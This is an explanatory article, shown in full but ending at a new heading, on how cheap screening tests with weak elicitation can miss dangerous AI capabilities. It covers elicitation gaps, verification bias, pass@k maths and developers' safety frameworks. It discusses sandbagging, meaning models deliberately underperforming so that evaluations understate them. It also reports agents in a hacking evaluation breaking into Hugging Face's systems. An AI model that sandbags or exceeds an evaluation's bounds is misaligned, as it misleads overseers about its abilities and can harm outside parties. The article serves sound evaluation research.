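# Weak elicitation in AI screening tests: how cheap evaluations miss dangerous capabilities

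## Screening tests, elicitation and missed capabilities

Companies that build large AI models, and the government institutes that test them, run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do things like break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Thorough evaluations can take weeks of work from security specialists or a controlled laboratory study with volunteers, so a developer with several models and a release schedule cannot run them on everything. Many evaluators therefore work in two tiers. They start with a quick, usually automated screening test (a screen). Only models that score high go on to a thorough confirmatory test, a step known as escalation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, which has "early warning evaluations" with "alert thresholds". OpenAI calls its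 own cut-off an "indicative threshold".

Screening saves money because models with low scores get no further testing. This is safe only if a low score means low capability, but the score also depends on how hard the tester tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

### A screen of fifty tasks

Suppose a developer screens its models for hacking ability with 50 tasks, which a program scores. The model gets one attempt at each task and can use up to one million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per attempt. It runs in a plain scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. If the model reaches the pass mark of 25 solved tasks, a team of security professionals studies it for a month. Otherwise, it gets no further testing.

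The developer's safety policy sets the danger level at 30 of the 50 tasks. Any model that can solve that many when skilled people try hard to get the best out of it must have extra safeguards. The pass mark is 25, which leaves a margin of five tasks.

A new model solves 18 tasks, and testing stops.

Suppose somebody tries harder with the same model, using a better scaffold, 50 times the tokens, several attempts at each task, and some fine-tuning (further training on examples of the work). The model now solves 35 tasks. This extra effort is elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The ability to solve the 17 additional tasks was a latent capability, which the model had all along but the screen's elicitation did not reveal. The elicitation gap is the difference between the two scores, here 17 tasks or 34 percentage points.

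An elicitation gap can only be measured against a specified stronger elicitation effort. With a still better scaffold the gap might be 20 tasks, and nobody knows how large it could get. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a capability test gives a lower bound, so protective measures have to go beyond it, but that nobody can be certain how far.

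The model in the example is a false negative, or miss, because it is above the danger level but scored below the pass mark. The five-task margin did not prevent this. A model that solves 35 tasks under strong elicitation still reaches the pass mark if the gap is 10 tasks or fewer, but a model exactly at the danger level reaches it only if the gap is five or fewer.

Two more terms describe the screen rather than any single model. As an invented example, suppose the developer runs it on 100 models, 20 of which are truly at or above the danger level.

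| | At or above the danger level (20 models) | Below the danger level (80 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 25 or more: escalation | 14 true positives | 8 false positives |
| Score below 25: testing stops | 6 false negatives (misses) | 72 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen catches (14 out of 20, or 70%). Specificity is the share of non-dangerous models that it lets pass (72 out of 80, or 90%).

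### Why a miss is worse than a false alarm

The 22 models in the top row of the table all go to the security professionals. If they do their job well, they find that eight of the models are harmless, and the screen's mistake has wasted eight months of study. No later step in the procedure checks the six misses in the bottom row, so if the error is ever discovered, it is by accident, through a user, an outside researcher or an attacker.

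Medicine has used two-stage testing for decades. When only people who test positive get a second test, and the errors of the two tests are independent, the overall sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, gives the example of a test with 95% sensitivity followed by one with 80%, which together catch 76% of cases. Even without independence, the pair can never catch more cases than the first test alone, however good the second test is.

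Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated the trade-off for COVID-19 in a population of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected. Everyone got a rapid antigen test with an assumed sensitivity of 70%, and only those who tested positive then got the slower, more accurate laboratory test. This cut the number of laboratory tests from 100,000 to 16,400, and reduced false positives from the 2,400 that the rapid test alone would have produced to 48. But the procedure missed 7,400 infected people, 6,000 of them at the rapid test, while the laboratory test alone would have missed 2,000.

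Pokharel and colleagues also simulated the opposite design, in which the negatives were sent on to the laboratory. It found 19,400 of the infected, with 3,952 false positives, but would have needed 83,600 laboratory tests. A developer who gave the expensive study to every low scorer would hardly be screening at all.

A first-tier screen most needs sensitivity when a second tier already exists to confirm its positives. Gass argues that specificity matters more than sensitivity when a disease is nearly gone, because most positive results are then false and health programmes waste years chasing them. If dangerous models are very rare, a screen that gives many false positives will waste a lot of expert time in the same way. But her argument concerns programmes that act directly on a count of positives, and one of her remedies is to add a confirmatory test. The number of misses also grows with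 the share of dangerous models among those tested, so a screen that did little harm when no model came near the danger level can do much more harm once many do.

The usual records also hide misses. If only high scorers get the confirmatory test, the developer's files contain no false negatives, and the screen appears to miss nothing. Statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer screen of 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Counting only biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But patients without a biopsy presumably have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients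 with the same scan result, and correcting for that lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

A few cases can change the corrected figure substantially. If two of the 40 had cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if only one did, it would be 87%. AI developers have a harder problem because they test a handful of models, while a hospital tests hundreds of patients. Any figure for the sensitivity of an AI screen is therefore doubtful unless a fair number of low-scoring models also took the expensive test.

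### Four causes of a miss

Weak elicitation is only one reason why a dangerous model might score 18 out of 50. The others need different remedies.

In weak elicitation, the tasks are suitable and the model is able to do them, but the test set-up keeps it from succeeding. The natural check is to allow more computing and see whether the score changes. In its post *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute treats any score that is still rising when the computing budget runs out as a lower bound, and notes that a failure may mean the budget was too small. A flat curve is harder to interpret. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it can mean that extra computing does not help, or that the test protocol gives the model no way to use it.

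Poor coverage is a fault in the choice of tasks. If all 50 tasks concern websites and the danger lies in attacks on power stations, no amount of elicitation on them will reveal it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a version of this problem in chemical and biological testing, where evaluations mostly assess single AI tools although a real project might combine several. According to the report, it is unclear whether such tests understate or overstate the risk.

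Chance is the third cause. Suppose elicitation is as strong as possible and the model is exactly at the danger level, with a 60% chance of solving each task. It should solve about 30 of the 50, but if the tasks are independent, it will solve fewer than 25 in roughly 6% of runs. With only 10 tasks and a pass mark of five, it will fall short in about 17% of runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied formal tests to published evaluations and concluded that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

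Careful elicitation also leaves fewer tasks for scoring, which makes the score more subject to chance. A tester who tunes prompts on the tasks used for the final score will overstate what the model can do, so good practice is to keep the two sets separate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests in *Best Practice* (2026) a rule of thumb of using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In a 50-task screen, that leaves 10 to 15 tasks to score, roughly the number at which chance starts to matter a lot, so a developer who wants careful elicitation also needs a bigger screen.

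The remaining cause is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. The AI Security Institute warns in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that this could lead to wrong safety assessments and policy decisions. The law firm CMS summarizes the Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The summary reports that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that as of January 2026 there was no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

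Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation in screening tests: standing in for a human adversary who will build scaffolds and fine-tune the model, and guarding against a model that behaves differently in deployment than in the test. A technique can serve one purpose well and the other poorly, but fine-tuning seems to help with both. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, prompting did not reliably bring out what sandbagging models could do, while training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. The training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, which makes sandbaggers harder to identify but gives a capability screen a better measurement of what the honest models can do.

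### What a cheap screen leaves out

Screens are cheap because they economise on the things that elicitation consists of. Four of them matter most:

- Tokens cost money, because every token takes computing time, and long runs also delay the result.
- Attempts multiply the bill, since ten tries at each task cost about ten times as much as one.
- Scaffolds and tools take engineers' time. Somebody has to build them, read through the model's failures and fix what went wrong, then do much of it again for the next model.
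- Fine-tuning needs worked examples, which experts may have to write, plus computing time and a kind of access to the model that outside testers often lack.

Tokens can cost less than one might guess. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with the security company Irregular, reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running the imaginary screen's 50 tasks once costs about $500, and attempting each task ten times costs about $5,000. A month of security professionals' time costs far more. The Institute attributes the expense to scale, because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and repeats, and this adds up for a developer who screens many versions of a model for several kinds of danger. For a single model close to release, saving money on tokens seems a poor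 reason to risk missing a dangerous capability. Engineering time and fine-tuning are harder to buy quickly.

### How the concern took shape

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, named the wider problem in *The Evals Gap* (November 2024). It argued that rigorous safety statements could require more and better evaluations than exist. People across the field told Apollo that existing tests could only spot-check a domain of risk. Apollo also called elicitation an unsolved research question. Evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" or to put an upper bound on what a model could do.

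Apollo compared missed capabilities to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests. Before release, developers have a few testers search for jailbreaks in limited time. Far more people use the model after release, and they find one within hours or days. Apollo conceded in a footnote that failing to find a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it existed.

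Later writers have sometimes used the phrase more narrowly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, uses "evals gap" to mean the difference between what a model can do and what it shows a naive tester. This is the elicitation gap, which is only one part of what Apollo described. The audit also shows that readers can rarely judge the elicitation behind a published score. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the testers had that reasoning switched on.

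*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that without elicitation, testers may seriously underestimate what a model can do and what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The Institute's techniques include prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The Institute also varies its elicitation effort to match different attackers, since a criminal with little money and a well-funded team will not get the same performance from the same model. It acknowledges that the work is "part science, part craft" and that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

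Official documents have since addressed the concern without settling it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests at the time generally could not rule out a given harmful capability. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that automated evaluations can be particularly valuable as a "baseline or screening tool", alongside periodic human review. It calls for elicitation only up to the level that the test's purpose requires. For a test that screens for dangerous capabilities, that level ought to be close to what a capable attacker could achieve. The Network takes no position on whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing count as good practice, and lists this as an open research question.

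## What developers and regulators let a negative screen decide

The developer in the invented example stopped testing at 18 tasks because its own rules allowed it to. Real developers publish such rules in safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would require the company to add safeguards and describe how it will test for them. The European Union's code of practice covers many of the same topics. All of these documents rely on low-effort tests at some point, but they differ in how much can be decided from a low score.

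### OpenAI's two tiers

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out both tiers of testing and who chooses between them. It covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

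OpenAI runs "Scalable Evaluations" on every model the framework covers before release. These are automated tests that use proxy tasks in place of the dangerous activity. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance. The results, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company.

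The group has three options:

- It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend safeguards.
- It can decide that the model has not. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and "recommend no further action".
- It can ask for a "Deep Dive" if it needs more evidence. This could be red-teaming by human experts, a laboratory study, an assessment by an outside organisation, or anything else the group requests.

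OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

These rules don't require a further look at a model that scores low, so the model that solved 18 tasks could be released without a confirmatory test. The group can still order a Deep Dive, and its decision is supposed to reflect all the available evidence, including how robust the test methods were.

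The introduction to OpenAI's procedure mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate the scalable evaluations. Doing some of these on models with low scores would directly remedy verification bias, but the procedure sets no schedule for them. It also makes outside testing of capabilities depend on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and gives the Capabilities Report as an example of what might prompt that view. If the screen misses a dangerous model, OpenAI may therefore not seek the outside testing that might have caught the danger.

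### A lower bound with no margin

OpenAI intends its evaluations to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI model. It asks testers to use the most capable system settings, the best scaffolds available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also asks them to match their effort to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can train further). The section on evaluation doesn't specify a token budget, number of attempts or amount of engineering time, so two teams could follow it and get quite different scores.

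OpenAI also concedes that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use and misuse. This fits poorly with the option to recommend no further action because, although a lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, clearing a model requires an upper bound, or at least a decent estimate of one.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, makes this objection and proposes a remedy. A developer can turn its test results into an upper bound by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much better elicitation and better tests would raise them. OpenAI mentions no such buffer. In the invented example, where the danger level was 30 tasks, a buffer of 10 would put the 18-task model at 28 and clear it. A buffer of 12 or more would put it at 30 or above, and the developer could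 not clear it. The decision therefore depends on the size of the buffer, and setting that size requires measuring how large elicitation gaps tend to be.

OpenAI says that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, but doesn't say how. Elsewhere in the same document, one response it suggests to sandbagging is to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without underperforming. The same reasoning would apply equally well to a model that scored low because its scaffold was bad, but OpenAI applies it only to deliberate underperformance.

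OpenAI's approach can fairly be defended, because a company that treated every negative result as worthless could never release anything without the full set of safeguards. OpenAI also promises to follow improvements in elicitation and to reassess its evaluations "as needed". However, that promise covers the tests and does not commit the company to retesting already cleared models with newer scaffolds.

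### How a negative spreads to other models

A footnote in the framework extends the effect of a negative result to models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one it has already found to be below High. (Distilling means training a second, usually smaller model to imitate the first. Quantizing means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run.) These derived models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

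Applying the original model's negative result to a quantized copy is sensible, since quantizing rarely makes a model more capable. Doing the same for a fine-tuned model is harder to justify, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to bring out a latent capability. If the screen missed a capability in the original, fine-tuned versions may display it, even though they are presumed safe from the start.

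The framework does cover incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, but someone has to notice the increase first, presumably with a low-effort test.

### Later statements, and the promised rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document has the same kind of automated screen and the same language about lower bounds, but adds that OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins". It gives the example of OpenAI treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This partly answers AI Lab Watch's objection, although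 OpenAI does not quantify the margin.

OpenAI also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The reason seems to be that these evaluations test a skill that is necessary for the dangerous activity but not sufficient. For example, a model that cannot repair a faulty laboratory protocol probably cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a model that can repair it might still fail at the other steps. This reasoning is sound if the model really lacks the skill. If the model failed because of weak elicitation, the test rules out nothing, so the failures that OpenAI trusts most here are also the results that most need good elicitation.

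On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. The announcement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a hacking evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement gave no date for a new version. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and it did not mention indicative thresholds or what a low score permits.

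No replacement appears to have come out since. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still classified the model GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, under the existing framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new practices, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. A safety case could in principle force a developer to argue, rather than assume, that a low score reflects low capability. OpenAI has not said that its safety cases will do this.

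### Other developers and the European code

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a more explicit stopping rule than OpenAI until it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, a preliminary assessment compared a new model with the last one to have gone through comprehensive testing. Anthropic could stop there unless the new model was "notably more capable", in which case it had to run a comprehensive assessment. It defined "notably more capable" as an improvement on automated tests in risky domains equivalent to at least four times the effective compute. Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the methods.

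The model also needed a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up, even if nothing else about it had changed. Negative results therefore expired as elicitation improved, which OpenAI's framework does not provide for. In that assessment, Anthropic had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get dangerous results from the model, and to forecast whether further elicitation would change that result before the next round of testing. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this two-step scheme.

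Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its alert threshold. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model is supposed to trigger the alert before it reaches a dangerous level, early enough to cover the time until the next round of tests. DeepMind can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. It says it seeks to give models appropriate scaffolding and other aids in these tests, but doesn't specify how much. The margin mainly protects against a model improving between tests. It will also absorb some under-elicitation, but a developer that relies on the same margin for both purposes has less protection than it thinks.

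The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it can use lighter, automated tests at chosen points during development, but these do not replace a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The full evaluations must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what realistic attackers could do. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part.

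The Code waives its requirement for independent outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks for each risk, give or take a negligible margin. It must also have no known differences from the reference model, such as in architecture or capabilities, that would be expected to increase the risk.

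Comparing two models in this way cancels out weak elicitation only if both have about the same elicitation gap. Suppose the reference model and the new model each solve 18 of 50 tasks on the screen. With strong elicitation, the reference model solves 22 and the new model solves 35, because the new model makes much better use of long runs and tools. The two models look equally safe on the screen. The condition about known differences might catch this if the developer has tested enough to find the difference.

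| Framework | What triggers deeper testing | Elicitation required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | A decision by the Safety Advisory Group, informed by scores against indicative thresholds | Approximate what the expected attacker could extract; best available scaffolds; almost no refusals; fine-tuning if OpenAI releases the weights | An internal committee, then leadership, with board oversight; outsiders if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it |
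| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | A fourfold gain in effective compute on risky tasks, or six months of progress in elicitation, or the judgement of the responsible officer | Match a realistic attacker's resources, including scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts | The chief executive and the responsible officer, with outside experts giving input |
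| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | A score at the alert threshold, set early to leave a margin | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other aids | Internal councils, which review the response once a model reaches the threshold |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Release on the EU market, whatever the lighter tests found | At least state of the art, matched to realistic attackers | Independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe or safer; the EU's AI Office receives a report |

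Only the European code makes thorough testing the default for a new model, and it allows an exception based on lightweight benchmarks. The developers' frameworks all allow some lightweight test result to end the evaluation, and each leaves the developer to judge whether its own elicitation was good enough.

### Below High: o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI first applied version 2 of its framework in April 2025, to the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither reached High in any category. According to the system card, a report that developers publish alongside a model, OpenAI did more than run a basic screen. It ran its scalable evaluations throughout training and again on the versions it meant to release, and it tried several kinds of elicitation, including special training to produce variants that do not refuse.

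In cybersecurity, the models tried more than 100 hacking puzzles, with standard attack tools and 12 attempts at each. o3 solved 89% of the puzzles at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. OpenAI concluded that neither model had succeeded sufficiently at professional level, but did not specify a sufficient score in its discussion of the puzzles.

A simulated attack on a small online retailer's network gave firmer evidence. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each configuration, and no model completed the attack alone or with a rough plan as a hint. Both new models often succeeded when OpenAI supplied partial solution code. With only hints, they tended to get stuck trying to gain control of the web server, so the negative result depended largely on that one obstacle. It is unclear whether a better scaffold would have got them past it. Neither model could finish an easier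 scenario unaided, which supports OpenAI's conclusion.

The biology results were closer. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. Only one version of the models scored above that, a version of o3 that could browse the web and did not refuse. Those two changes in the test conditions moved the same model from below the median expert to above it. Some of that gain may be spurious, because the questions came from a published set and a model with web access can look up answers. All the versions scored below 54%, the score for the experts' consensus answers.

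OpenAI wrote that several of its biology evaluations showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. It also repeated that its results were lower bounds. Together, these statements make the negative result look fragile, because a model that scores just under a threshold could be over it if elicitation was even slightly weak. The published confidence intervals cover chance variation between attempts at the same problems, but not any shortfall in elicitation.

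OpenAI also gave the American and British government institutes and several private evaluators early access to test the models. Pattern Labs, a security firm, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It judged that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, had 15 days with earlier versions of the models and a subset of OpenAI's internal results. It did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's summary, METR cautioned that testing a model only after training supports limited assurances, and that accounting for known elicitation gaps may be important for stronger assurances.

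### From "cannot rule out" to Critical: GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to assume new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If a developer applies the High safeguards regardless of the test result, a false negative at that level does much less damage, and the main concern becomes a false negative at the Critical level.

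On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra, its first model to raise that question. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI based its conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It called the evidence preliminary but immediately restricted network access, monitored all of the model's work as an agent, and paused any internal use of Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules.

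OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in the deeper tests that followed, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

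OpenAI handled doubt differently in the two cases. In April 2025 it classified models as below High in biology, though it described them as on the cusp of High. In August 2026 it imposed controls on a model that might be Critical before it knew whether it was. The later practice is safer, but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and estimated that its expanded monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Avoiding such delays and extra computing gives a company a reason to prefer a clear negative.

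Astra is a poor test of the screening problem, though, because its early scores were high. The cheap evaluations had already given OpenAI reason for suspicion, so it could say that it was unable to rule out Critical.

No developer seems to have publicly reversed a decision to clear a model. When OpenAI added a section on the models' written reasoning to the o3 and o4-mini system card in April 2026, a year after release, it left the original finding in place. The lack of reversals is only weak evidence that such findings are correct, because developers rarely retest an old model with new elicitation methods once a stronger one has replaced it, and o3 is no longer in production. Rerunning the 2025 evaluations on o3 with 2026 scaffolds and larger token budgets would show how much the original tests missed.

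## Too few tokens and too few attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done part of that work, using its own hacking tasks rather than OpenAI's. Its June 2026 paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reports runs in which o3 and nine later models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate of o3 was still rising at that limit.

Of the things that cheap screens leave out, attempts and tokens are the easiest to put numbers on, especially attempts.

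### When every attempt fails

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a task once and solve it the next time. Suppose it has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts don't affect each other. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore:

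pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a screen with five attempts misses the capability 90% of the time, because 0.98^5 is about 0.90. It takes 149 attempts to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. In its tests of o3, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle and 30 at the simulated network attack. At a 2% success rate, 12 attempts would miss the capability 78% of the time, and 30 would miss it 55% of the time.

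AISI's network range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, an evaluation would miss the capability 70% of the time with one run, 34% with three, and 4% with nine.

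Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. It could plausibly be as low as 7%, in which case nine runs would all fail 52% of the time. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

Counting partial progress makes an unlucky run less misleading. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A screen that recorded steps would probably have flagged Mythos Preview as unusual even in a run it didn't finish. But the steps are not equally hard, and an average of 22 doesn't show whether a model can ever complete the last ten.

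Evaluators never know p exactly, and putting a measured success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The standard remedy is to run n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of those attempts, and 35 of them include no success. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 71%, compared with 66% from the simple formula.

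*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for this estimate. The number of attempts must be reasonably large compared with k, and the attempts must be independent. The range illustrates the first condition. Only seven of the ten runs failed, so every group of nine contains a success and the estimate of pass@9 is 100%, which isn't credible. The second condition fails if something like a broken tool spoils every attempt, and repeating the attempts then doesn't help.

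Neither formula helps when a screen records no successes. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, its measured success rate is zero, and the simple formula then predicts failure for any number of attempts.

### Why an average success rate misleads

The gain from more attempts depends on how the success rate varies between tasks, so it can't be calculated by using the average rate as p. In the invented screen, the model solved 18 of 50 tasks, an average of 36%. If p were 0.36 for every task, ten attempts would solve each task 99% of the time, for a total of 49 or 50 tasks. But if the model always solves the same 18 tasks and can never solve the other 32, ten attempts will solve exactly 18.

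Real sets of tasks fall somewhere in between. This is one possible mixture with the same score:

| Tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Expected to be solved with 1 attempt | With 10 attempts | With 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 easy | 90% | 12.6 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 12 medium | 40% | 4.8 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 12 hard | 5% | 0.6 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 12 impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 50 | 36% on average | 18.0 | 30.7 | 37.9 |

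This model exceeds the danger level of 30 tasks when it gets ten attempts at each task, but it fell seven tasks short in the screen, which allowed only one. Hard tasks account for almost none of the one-attempt score and nearly a third of the ten-attempt score. The gain from extra attempts therefore depends on how many tasks the model solves only rarely, and a screen with one attempt per task can't distinguish those from tasks it can never solve.

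Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts raise the share of problems a model solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On programming-contest problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

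Repeated attempts were also a cheap way to improve a weak model's results. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software faults with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80, while the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt at each, for $51. An attacker without access to the best models could likewise run a weaker one several times.

Eight small models from the Pythia family solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because their training had included less code. Allowing many attempts therefore doesn't make every model look capable, which partly answers the worry that a screen would flag everything.

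Brown and colleagues found that success kept rising over a surprisingly wide range of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this is a puzzle. On any single task, the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with more attempts, so success should quickly approach certainty. Across a whole set of tasks, it often rises much more slowly, following a power law:

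−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the tasks. If b is 0.5, halving the left-hand side takes four times as many attempts. Once the model has solved most of the tasks, the left-hand side is close to the share still unsolved. The share of solved tasks rises slowly because some tasks have a very small p. The chance that the model has not yet solved a given task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but there are always some tasks left that need many more.

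Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on Pythia models solving mathematics problems and on attempts to jailbreak larger models. They also turned it into a forecasting method, which estimates how p is distributed across the tasks and calculates the curve from that, rather than extending the curve by eye. On artificial data, this matched the accuracy of the usual method with roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computing. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for predicting rare capabilities from a few attempts.

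Forecasts like these could make a screen with few attempts much more informative, but they are weak where they are most needed, on tasks the model fails every time. If a model fails a task 100 times, p might be 0.1% or zero, and the method has to estimate it from an assumed shape for the distribution. That may work well for predicting the average score over many tasks, but it is little help in judging whether the model can do the one task that matters most.

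### How much larger token budgets add

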